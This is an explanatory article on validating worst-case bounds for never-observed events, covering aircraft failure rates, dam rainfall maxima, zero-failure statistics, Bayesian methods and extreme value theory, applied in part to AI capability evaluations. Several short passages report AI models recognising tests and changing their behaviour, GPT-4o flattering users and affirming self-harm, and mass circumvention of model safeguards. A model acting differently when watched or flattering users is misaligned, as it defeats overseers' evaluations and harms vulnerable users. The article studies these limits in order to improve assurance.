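# Validating worst-case capability bounds when the event has never been observed

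## What a worst-case bound claims and why a clean record is weak evidence

A worst-case bound is a claim, made with a stated confidence, that a frequency, size or capability does not exceed a stated value. Aviation regulators rely on such bounds when they approve an airliner, dam engineers when they size a spillway, and AI developers when they decide whether to release a model. Most bounds that matter concern tail events, which are far rarer or more extreme than the outcomes usually observed. Often the event has never happened to the system in question, and sometimes it has never happened anywhere, so nobody can compare the bound with a record of past cases. The bound has to be based on tests in which the event did not occur, physical limits, and analysis of the system's parts, with an allowance for whatever these may have missed.

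### Frequency, size and capability

A bound on frequency limits how often something happens. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, applies one to system failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), such a failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the whole operational life of all airplanes of the type. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

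A bound on size limits how large an event can be when it occurs. For example, many American dams whose failure would probably kill people must withstand the probable maximum precipitation. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) defines this as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, over a storm area of given size, at a particular place and time of year. Hydrologists calculate the flood this rainfall would cause, and the dam must pass that flood without failing. The flood is the dam's design basis, meaning the most severe conditions that engineers design a system to withstand.

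A capability bound states a limit on what a system can do at all. For an AI model, the claim might be that no user, however skilled, patient and well equipped, can get the model to break into a company's network. Developers tie such claims to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's procedure, which starts with preliminary tests. If these cannot rule out proficiency in a hazardous capability, the provider runs deeper tests, with better prompts, further training and software tools, to see whether the model has met the threshold.

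A capability bound and a frequency bound on the same model can be very different. A model that can write working attack code, but declines to in all but one request in a million, has a high capability and a low frequency. The low frequency is little reassurance if a determined user can find that one request.

### The parts of a complete bound

A complete bound has seven parts: the event, the conditions of use, the exposure, the value, the confidence, the assumptions and the expiry date. Exposure is the amount of operation or testing in which the event could have occurred, counted in hours, demands, miles or queries.

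The table below compares three real cases with this list. The first two come from the FAA and the National Academies. The third uses the items that the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says evaluation reports on AI models should document.

| Part | Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | Maximum rainfall for a dam | Evaluation of an AI model |
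|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Greatest possible depth of rain for a duration | Task specification |
| Conditions | Approved design, operation and maintenance | Place, storm area, time of year | System version, environment and interaction |
| Exposure | Flight hours | None: the limit covers every storm | Elicitation procedure (the effort to draw the ability out) |
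| Value | On the order of 10⁻⁹ per hour or less | A depth of rain | Success criteria |
| Confidence | Engineering judgment beside the calculation | None | Not on the list |
| Assumptions | Justification of assumptions, data sources and techniques | A physical maximum exists; the climate holds steady | Assumptions that link observed behaviour to risk |
| Expiry | Reassessment after a modification | None | Not on the list |

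A claim that lacks one of these parts can sound complete and still rule nothing out. For example, "The model is not dangerous" doesn't specify an event or a value, so no test result could contradict it.

A worst-case bound is also incomplete without the conditions under which it holds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that a system's hazards lie in its environment, so safety can only be assessed for the system and environment together. This is why the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. An AI developer who tests a model with restricted access has bounded the risk only for that arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the same model may present different risks when it gains more powerful tools, serves other users or moves to another institution.

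Even a low failure rate can produce frequent failures if a system handles enough queries. At a rate of one failure per ten million queries, a service that answers a hundred million queries a day would produce ten failures daily on average.

The rainfall maximum is an example of a bound stated without a confidence level. The National Academies found that current methods give it neither a yearly probability nor a quantified uncertainty, so a dam owner cannot tell whether the chance of a larger storm is one in ten thousand a year or one in ten million. In September 1983, a storm at Prescott, Arizona, dropped 1.14 times the stated maximum for its storm type, measured over six hours and 100 square kilometres.

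Assumptions deserve the closest reading because bounds tend to fail when an assumption is wrong. The FAA considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, and asks applicants to justify their assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build what the specification required, and they trace the accidents to the earlier work of setting and checking the safety requirements. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, where the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. The example fits their general claim well, but they give no accident counts to support it.

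A bound can become outdated. The federal rainfall maximum for the Carolinas dates from 1978 and was still in use when the National Academies reported, although it does not account for the later Hurricanes Fran, Floyd, Matthew and Florence. An old bound is not necessarily too low. Several newer state studies in the eastern United States produced maxima 20 to 60 percent below the federal ones, largely because they restricted the regions to which analysts may transfer certain record storms. Designers on two Colorado dam projects tied their figures to a specific period by multiplying the rainfall by 1.07 to cover the warming they expected between 2020 and 2070.

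### Why a clean record is weak evidence

A feared event may not have occurred during a system's operation or a model's tests because it is impossible or very rare, but a clean record can also result from too little exposure, mild conditions, or a poor search.

Small exposure is the easiest of these to quantify. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten research papers for signs that outsiders had verified the central claim and found none. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such signs still extends to 27.8%, so finding none in ten is compatible with a practice found in more than a quarter of all papers. The same arithmetic applies to ten tests without a failure.

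Mild conditions are harder to notice because hours without a failure accumulate anyway. In October 2015, rain in South Carolina exceeded 20 inches in three days at many locations, more than the depth that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year. Fifty dams failed. The quiet decades before that week were evidence of how the dams performed in ordinary rain. AI testing has a similar problem, since some models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this awareness in a Claude model that it declined to treat its own results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

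A poor search can miss an event that is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the examples of tests that omit a relevant ability and tests that examine components separately when the dangerous behaviour appears only in combination. A better search can find many problems. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition whose participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use.

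The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on how likely the event was to be observed if it was possible. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. If the test would detect an existing ability one time in five, a negative result raises the probability of absence from 50% to only 56%. If the test would detect it 19 times in 20, the same result raises the probability to 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking of all safety evidence how much a finding adds to prior belief and whether it would support the opposite claim nearly as well.

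### Randomness, ignorance and averages

A bound involves both randomness in how often the system fails, which would remain even if analysts knew everything about it, and ignorance about whether they have understood the system correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the two by asking how safe the system is and how confident assessors can be in that judgment. For example, an assessor may be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which means expecting such judgments to be wrong one time in twenty.

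The chance that the analysis is wrong can matter far more than the failure rate it claims. Suppose the assessor's claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a one-in-twenty chance of resting on a faulty analysis, in which case the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The average rate is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷, some 500 times the rate claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error in the analysis. Calculating the claimed rate to more decimal places would not help. Uncertainty about a capability bound comes almost entirely from what the testers don't know, since a model either can or cannot do the task for a sufficiently able user.

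An average failure rate can hide much higher risk in particular cases. The FAA's figure is an average per flight hour, so some hours could be much riskier. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, a rule that does not depend on averages. Navaie argues that for an AI system that scores 99.9% on a test, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative to a safety assessor than the score, because the safety claim must exclude those cases. When a few outcomes are vastly worse than the rest, a system can perform well on average and still have an intolerable worst case. The problem is worse when an attacker chooses the inputs, because typical inputs then no longer represent how the system is used.

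### Showing presence and showing absence

Capability bounds suffer from an asymmetry. One success proves that a model has an ability. A failed attempt proves only that this attempt failed.

One successful method proves that a model can do something, but the claim that it cannot covers every method, including every prompt, every tool and every round of further training within the means of the users in question. Testers try only some of these methods, so their best result can equal or fall short of the best result among all methods, but never exceed it. Their result is therefore a lower bound on the capability, while the safety claim needs an upper bound.

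Bengio and colleagues write that the worst behaviours an assessment finds can typically serve only as a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do, so most evaluations lean towards underestimating it. They cite OpenAI's evaluations of April 2025, which reportedly missed excessive flattery and agreement in its model GPT-4o. The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Testers can narrow the gap by removing the model's trained refusals, giving it tools, or making small changes to its internal parameters. Bengio and colleagues still hold that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about a model's worst case. They report no new experiment on this point. Their claim rests on the logic above and on broad agreement among the contributors, who include staff of the leading developers.

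Navaie adds that the possible inputs to a capable AI system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover them. An upper bound may still be possible in some cases, but the tester needs a further premise that the search was at least as strong as any a real attacker would mount. Assessors do not often find that premise properly defended. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the provider quoted earlier half marks on it, because the provider listed good techniques without explaining why they would match the efforts of likely attackers.

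### From definition to certification

Engineers set out premises of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. AI developers have since adopted the term, often for arguments that a model cannot do serious harm. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many of these arguments begin too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. They read much of the AI literature as treating a model as safe because its developer could not find a problem at release, which amounts to relying on a clean record.

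The traditional order of work guards against this. Engineers first describe the environment, identify the hazards and fix the acceptable failure rate, before they know how the tests will turn out. They then estimate the value and widen it to allow for errors in the data, the model and the search. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the early steps are hard for general-purpose AI because its developers do not know where others will deploy it, and that the later steps are hard because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Review comes next. In their method, the reviewers write each doubt into the case, and someone must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The last step is certification, in which an authority decides whether the system may operate under the conditions stated in the case.

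## How much a record with no failures proves

The simplest bound to calculate is an upper limit on how often a system fails, based on a series of trials with no failures. The formula needs only the number of trials and a confidence level. It works well for modest claims, such as at most one failure in 1,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act). Demonstrating the failure rates that aviation requires with this formula would take more testing than anyone can do, so assessors have to combine the test record with other evidence.

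### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

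When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 99% confidence, it is close to 4.6/n.

By this rule, 3,000 demands without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 (the exact minimum is 2,995). A claim of at most one failure in 10⁹ hours needs about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives the same figures in a table that Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-1,000 claim would then need about 4,700 demands.

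The 95% means that a system that fails more often than the bound would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the system under test has a 95% probability of being good enough. Suppose the target is at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and a factory makes only systems that fail slightly more often than that. About 5% of them would complete a test of 3,000 demands without failing, but none of them would meet the target. To estimate the probability that a particular system meets the target, an assessor also needs an estimate of how likely good and bad systems were before the test.

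### Why testing cannot demonstrate one failure in a billion hours

Running many copies at once shortens a test, but not enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they note that budgets rarely cover more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

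Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults that testers have already found and fixed. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and about 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend to the required rate, which took 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across six programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued. Faster testing shortens this for slow systems. If a system receives one input a minute and testers can run it a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last fault would take between 19 and 66 years.

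Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why reliability improves more slowly as faults are removed. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and removing them leaves those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

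They also calculated how long a program that has run cleanly for t hours is likely to continue. Their calculation is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, meaning the probabilities that an assessor gives to the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the test results. An assessor with no relevant knowledge might treat all failure rates as equally plausible. After t clean hours, a failure rate λ then has a weight proportional to e^(−λt), since high rates make a clean run unlikely. Averaging the chance of surviving a further s hours, e^(−λs), over these weights gives

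t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the result is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and only a one-in-ten chance of 9,000 more. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must already have observed a billion. Other ways of representing ignorance give somewhat different numbers, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that these differences cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

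Evidence about how developers built the system gives only limited assurance. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Developers can also write several versions of a program separately and use the majority output, but experiments found that such versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, a form of common-cause failure.

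Even so, the aviation requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with a critical system that fails on average once in 10⁹ hours, would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. They conclude that society sometimes needs a level of reliability that nobody can demonstrate before the system enters service.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and found its message still valid. Requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, compared with once in 10⁷ for its predecessor 20 years earlier. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts then shifted to whether the test equipment could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also clarified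 that they had never proposed a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though others often cited them for it, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on the confidence behind each claim.

### Adding prior evidence cautiously

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it, from analysing its design or from experience with similar systems. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that the assessor can justify, and fills in the rest in the least favourable way.

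The method grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software that protects the reactor was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and a review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Some people at the time seem to have reasoned that fair confidence in one in 10,000 justified treating one in 1,000 as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when such an argument is valid.

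They start with an expert who will say only that the probability of failure is below y, with confidence 1 − x. Many priors fit this statement. The most pessimistic one puts all the expert's confidence at y itself, the worst value the statement allows, and all the doubt at 1, meaning a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

With 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the result is about 0.0101, or one failure in 99 demands. Almost all of that comes from the 1% of doubt. To treat 10⁻³ as a safe figure, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. The Sizewell reasoning therefore fails at any confidence an expert is likely to have before testing.

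Testing improves the result quickly, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. For an expert with 99% confidence in 0.0005, the cautious figure is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. More testing brings it closer to 0.0005 but never below. The expert hasn't specified how the probability is distributed below that value, so the method assumes the worst there.

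### The worst-case prior for a confidence claim

Regulators often ask how confident an assessor can be that the failure probability is below a required value. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident before testing that the probability is below 10⁻⁴, need to show that it is below 10⁻³, and then observe 1,000 demands without a failure. Three choices determine the least favourable prior.

1. The 90% must lie at or below 10⁻⁴. It goes exactly at 10⁻⁴, because systems with lower failure rates would pass the test more easily and gain more credit from it.
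2. The other 10% could lie anywhere above 10⁻⁴. Any part of it between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ would count in the system's favour, so none goes there.
3. The 10% therefore goes above 10⁻³, and as close to it as possible. A system that barely misses the requirement is the bad system most likely to survive the test.

A system at 10⁻⁴ passes 1,000 demands with probability 0.905, and a system at 10⁻³ with probability 0.368. The confidence after testing is

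(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957

The assessor can claim 95.7% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most 10⁻³, and every other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least as much confidence. The classical rule would need about 3,000 demands without failure to reach 95%. The table below repeats the calculation for other test lengths and for an assessor with only 10% prior confidence in 10⁻⁴.

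| Clean demands | Classical confidence in 10⁻³ | Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 95.7% | 21.5% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 99.3% | 62.3% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 99.95% | 96.1% |

Classical and Bayesian confidence mean different things, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but decision makers use both the same way. The last column shows that the method can also be much more demanding than the classical rule.

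### Autonomous vehicles

The formula behind this calculation comes from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applies it to self-driving cars and compares the results with a well-known RAND Corporation study that used the classical method. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does at least as well, the RAND method requires 275 million miles without a death.

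Zhao and colleagues supposed that the manufacturer had aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the manufacturer had succeeded would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. Waymo, which had the most prominent test programme, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by then.

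Zhao and colleagues use the 90% figure as an illustration and do not claim that it is justified for any real car. They suggest this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These subsystems need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. No matter how many miles the car drives, the method never supports a rate below the one in which the assessor had prior confidence.

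Deaths during testing sharply increase the mileage required. In one example, the assessor wants to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers from a record with 43 deaths. The RAND method needs about 5 billion miles, and the conservative method, with the same 90% prior confidence as before, needs about 79 billion.

### How caution can produce optimism

A prior that looks pessimistic before the test can produce an optimistic result after it. Suppose the assessor in the worked example had put the 10% of doubt on systems that fail every time, the most pessimistic choice before any testing. A single demand handled without failure would then rule out those systems, and the assessor would be certain that the failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁴.

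The mistake can also be subtler. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, gives results that are too favourable for another, such as the confidence in a bound. In the worked example with 300 clean demands, the worst prior for the average failure rate puts the doubtful 10% at about 0.0036. Using that prior to calculate confidence in a bound of 10⁻³ gives 96.2%, but the correct worst case is 92.2%, so an assessor who required 95% would wrongly accept the system.

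Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe conservatism as relative, because which prior is cautious depends on the claim, the observations, the statistical model and the beliefs the assessor can justify. They add that the worst-case prior is a device for finding the lowest result compatible with those beliefs. It does not represent what the assessor believes, since it treats almost every failure rate as impossible. The assessor must recalculate it for each new claim.

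### The probability of perfection

Software does not wear out, so a program without faults will never fail. An assessor may therefore have some confidence that the failure probability is exactly zero, and this confidence is called the probability of perfection. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) show that such a claim is valuable for systems with long service lives, because the chance of surviving any number of future demands is at least the probability of perfection. To be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 demands, an assessor must show either a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ per demand or a 90% probability that the system has no relevant faults.

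If a system has a 50% probability of perfection and has run for a year without failing, its chance of surviving another year of the same use is at least 83%, whatever its failure rate would be if it were imperfect. With a 90% probability of perfection, the chance is at least 97%. An assessor with no prior knowledge could claim only 50%. The first two figures fall back toward the probability of perfection as the forecast gets longer.

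That probability is not enough on its own when the consequences are severe. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software that has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic fault. Few people would accept the remaining 10% risk if such a fault could cause one failure in every 100 flights. Tests would have to rule out failure rates that high, which is far easier than demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹.

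Evidence for perfection is hard to obtain. A formal proof applies to a formal description of a program and its environment, which may not match the real ones. Developers can also cite earlier products of the same process that never showed a fault, but nobody can be certain that those products were fault-free. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, an assessor without prior opinions would need 98 perfect products out of 98 to reach a 99% probability that the next one is perfect. The approach suits small, simple programs best. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it suits machine-learned components poorly, because engineers cannot yet prove that such components are correctly designed.

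### Whether the trials meet the conditions

All these results depend on conditions that the test record cannot confirm. The trials must be independent and representative of real use, the system must stay the same, and the testers must notice every failure. Daniels and Tudor, two software safety engineers, argue that software rarely meets these conditions and that the resulting failure rates are too optimistic.

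In their first example, trials are not independent because the program keeps a counter that causes an error when it returns to zero after 65,535. The program passes 65,535 trials and is certain to fail the next one, although the 3/n rule would have put the failure probability below one in 20,000. Weaker dependence also matters. If demands come in groups of ten that always pass or fail together, 3,000 clean demands count as only 300, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed the conservative results.

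The test conditions also need to represent real use. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, about 35,000 hours, and fail the next day. Running many copies does not solve this problem, because a million copies that each run for one hour produce a million hours of data but cannot expose faults that appear in the second hour. Representative testing is even harder for language models because their users choose the inputs.

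In their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (2022), Littlewood and Strigini call the date example a textbook sampling mistake, since a proper test would cover all the dates on which the program will run. They agree that the simple model does not suit every system, and they point to more general models for those it does not fit. They consider it reasonable for reactor protection systems, where demands may come a year apart and one outcome is unlikely to affect the next. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, similarly argues that the examples do not meet the conditions for using the model. This defence is mathematically correct, but the assessor must know about the counter or the leap year to design a proper test, and the faults nobody has thought of matter most for a worst-case bound.

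A past record is weaker evidence once the system or its conditions of use change. IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, consider this too strict, because a small change doesn't make old evidence worthless. But the value of old evidence can fall quickly. In the vehicle study, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs about 19 million further miles there. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than a new assessment would require if the assessor started out 90% confident that the car was safe in that city. A record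 of steady improvement can't replace these miles, because the latest update may have made the car worse.

Unnoticed failures weaken the bound. If the testers recognise only a share d of all failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn). If they miss half, 3,000 demands with no observed failures support a bound of only one in 500. Butler and Finelli also note that checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

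### Whether the prior carries the result

The strong results above come more from the assessor's prior confidence than from the test. In the worked example, a prior confidence of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that the system is good. In the worst case, 1,000 clean demands multiply these odds by about 2.5, which raises them to about 22 to 1, or 95.7% confidence. If the right prior confidence were 80%, the result would be 90.8%.

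Expert opinions about failure rates may be unreliable. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters do. But experts in critical software see few systems and rarely learn their true failure rates.

Defenders of the method reply that an assessor cannot avoid prior assumptions by leaving them unstated. In the vehicle study, a Bayesian who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely gets an answer that differs from the classical one by a single mile. Conservative Bayesian inference requires one explicit number, which a reviewer can challenge, and it removes the hidden assumptions about the rest of the prior. Daniels and Tudor favour relying instead on DO-178C, the standard for developing aircraft software, and on nearly 30 years of good service under it and the previous version, DO-178B.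 Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a statistical argument too, but one that lacks numbers. To complete it, someone would have to show that most systems built to the standard achieved 10⁻⁹ and that the standard was the reason.

This answers the objection about the shape of the prior, but the assessor must still justify the one number they supply. That number matters more when the claim is stricter. At Sizewell B, extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence, so the case no longer depended on the earlier judgement. For much stricter targets, testing cannot provide that support before the system enters service. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand, and can reach that conclusion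 only by essentially believing it before the test begins.

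## Bounding an event larger than any on record

Counting trials without a failure can bound how often a system fails, but a dam engineer also has to know how large a flood can get. The river has usually flooded many times, but never badly enough to overtop the dam, so the engineer has to bound a larger flood using data on smaller ones. Statisticians fit a curve to the largest recorded floods and extend it to rarer ones, which gives a flood size for each probability. Meteorologists instead estimate the heaviest rain that the atmosphere could drop on the river's basin, and engineers calculate the flood that would follow. This gives a single maximum with no probability attached.

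### Extreme value theory

A curve that fits thousands of days of moderate river flow can be badly wrong about the worst flood in 10,000 years. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, avoids this problem by using only the largest observations. Researchers have recently applied it to language models too.

The block maxima method divides the record into equal periods, usually years, and keeps the largest flood from each. If the periods are long enough, these maxima approximately follow the generalised extreme value distribution. The probability that a year's largest flood is no larger than z is then

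F(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ moves the curve left or right, the scale σ stretches it, and the shape ξ determines how quickly floods become rarer as they get larger.

Block maxima waste some data, because the second-largest flood of a wet year may be bigger than the largest flood of a dry one. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every flood above a high threshold u. The amounts by which these floods exceed u approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution. If a flood has passed u, the probability that it also exceeds x is

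[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same in both formulas, but the scale generally differs. When ξ is negative, floods have an upper limit at u − σ/ξ. When ξ is zero, there is no limit, but the probability falls exponentially with flood size, so very large floods are rare. When ξ is positive, the probability falls much more slowly, which statisticians call a heavy tail, and floods several times larger than any on record remain plausible. Some hydrologists write ξ with the opposite sign, which makes it easy to misread a published value.

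Mathematicians have proved that both distributions are correct in the limit as the blocks become infinitely long or the threshold infinitely high. The National Academies note that in practice, analysts must rely on judgment to decide whether a block is long enough. With 50 years of data, one year is often the longest practical block.

### Return levels

A return level is the size that events exceed on average once in a stated number of years. To find it, suppose the river passes the threshold λ times a year on average. Multiplying λ by the generalised Pareto probability gives the yearly rate of floods larger than x. Setting this rate equal to 1/N and solving for x gives the N-year return level:

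x_N = u + (σ/ξ)[(λN)^ξ − 1]

If ξ is zero, the formula becomes x_N = u + σ ln(λN).

Suppose a river exceeds 100 cubic metres per second once a year on average, and the scale is 20. The table shows the return levels for three values of ξ.

| Return period | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 141 | 146 | 158 |
| 100 years | 174 | 192 | 251 |
| 1,000 years | 200 | 238 | 398 |
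| 10,000 years | 220 | 284 | 631 |
| 1,000,000 years | 250 | 376 | 1,585 |
| Upper limit | 300 | None | None |

The three rivers look similar over ten years, but at 10,000 years the largest estimate is nearly three times the smallest, even though all three have the same threshold, scale and number of floods a year.

The National Academies use the annual exceedance probability, the chance that an event exceeds a given size in a given year. They avoid terms such as "100-year storm" because people misinterpret them and the risk changes with the climate. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and so about a 40% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years.

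### Why a short record cannot settle the shape

Assessors usually estimate ξ by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the recorded floods most probable. The standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of floods above the threshold. With 50 floods and a true ξ of zero, this is 0.14, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. The ξ values in all three columns of the table fall within this interval. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would require about 1,500 floods above the threshold, or about 1,500 years of records for this river.

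Fifty years without a flood above 200 is too little evidence to rule out a heavy tail. If ξ is 0.2, the river exceeds 200 about once every 32 years, but it still has a 21% chance of going 50 years without doing so. If ξ is −0.1, that chance is 95%. The record therefore favours the thinner tail (ξ = −0.1) by a factor of about 4.5.

The uncertainty in the return level is larger still. The quickest way to calculate it is the delta method, which replaces the return-level formula with a straight-line approximation around the best estimate. For 50 floods and a ξ of zero, the 10,000-year level is 284 ± 191. The lower end, 93, cannot be right, because the river passes 100 about once a year. The National Academies mention better methods, including profile likelihood, which keeps every return level that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. The resulting interval usually extends much further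 above the best estimate than below it. A designer who wants a worst-case bound should use the upper end of that interval, since the best estimate does not account for the uncertainty from a short record.

### Checks on the fitted curve

Before fitting a model, assessors check that the floods are separate events. One storm can raise a river above the threshold on several days, so they group the peaks from each storm and keep only the highest.

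The next step is to choose the threshold. A low threshold lets ordinary floods distort the fit, while a high one leaves few floods to fit. To help choose it, analysts often plot the average excess, which is the average amount by which floods exceed the threshold, against the threshold itself. Above a suitable threshold, this plot should be a straight line that is level when ξ is zero, rises when ξ is positive and falls when ξ is negative. In the example with ξ = 0.2, the average excess rises from 25 above a threshold of 100 to 37.5 above 150. With ξ = −0.1, it falls from 18.2 to 13.6. But a 50-year record would have only about three to seven floods above 150, so one unusual flood can change the line's slope.

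Assessors also refit the curve at several thresholds to see whether ξ stays steady, and compare the recorded floods with the sizes the curve predicts. Refitting without the largest flood is also worthwhile. If the 10,000-year level then drops by half, the bound depends heavily on that one event. To look for a trend, assessors can fit the curve to the older half of the record and count how many later floods exceed its return levels. But these checks only cover flood sizes in the record, so a curve can pass all of them and still be badly wrong at 10,000 years.

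Pooling records from many gauges gives a larger sample, which the National Academies describe as trading space for time. The gauges must be in similar climates. Forty gauges with 50 years of records each provide 2,000 gauge-years, but this overstates the evidence if the same storms hit many of them. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) uses pooled data for its national rainfall estimates and advises against using them for events rarer than once in 1,000 years. Studies for individual dams have nevertheless extended similar methods to annual probabilities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸.

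### How analysts build a physical maximum

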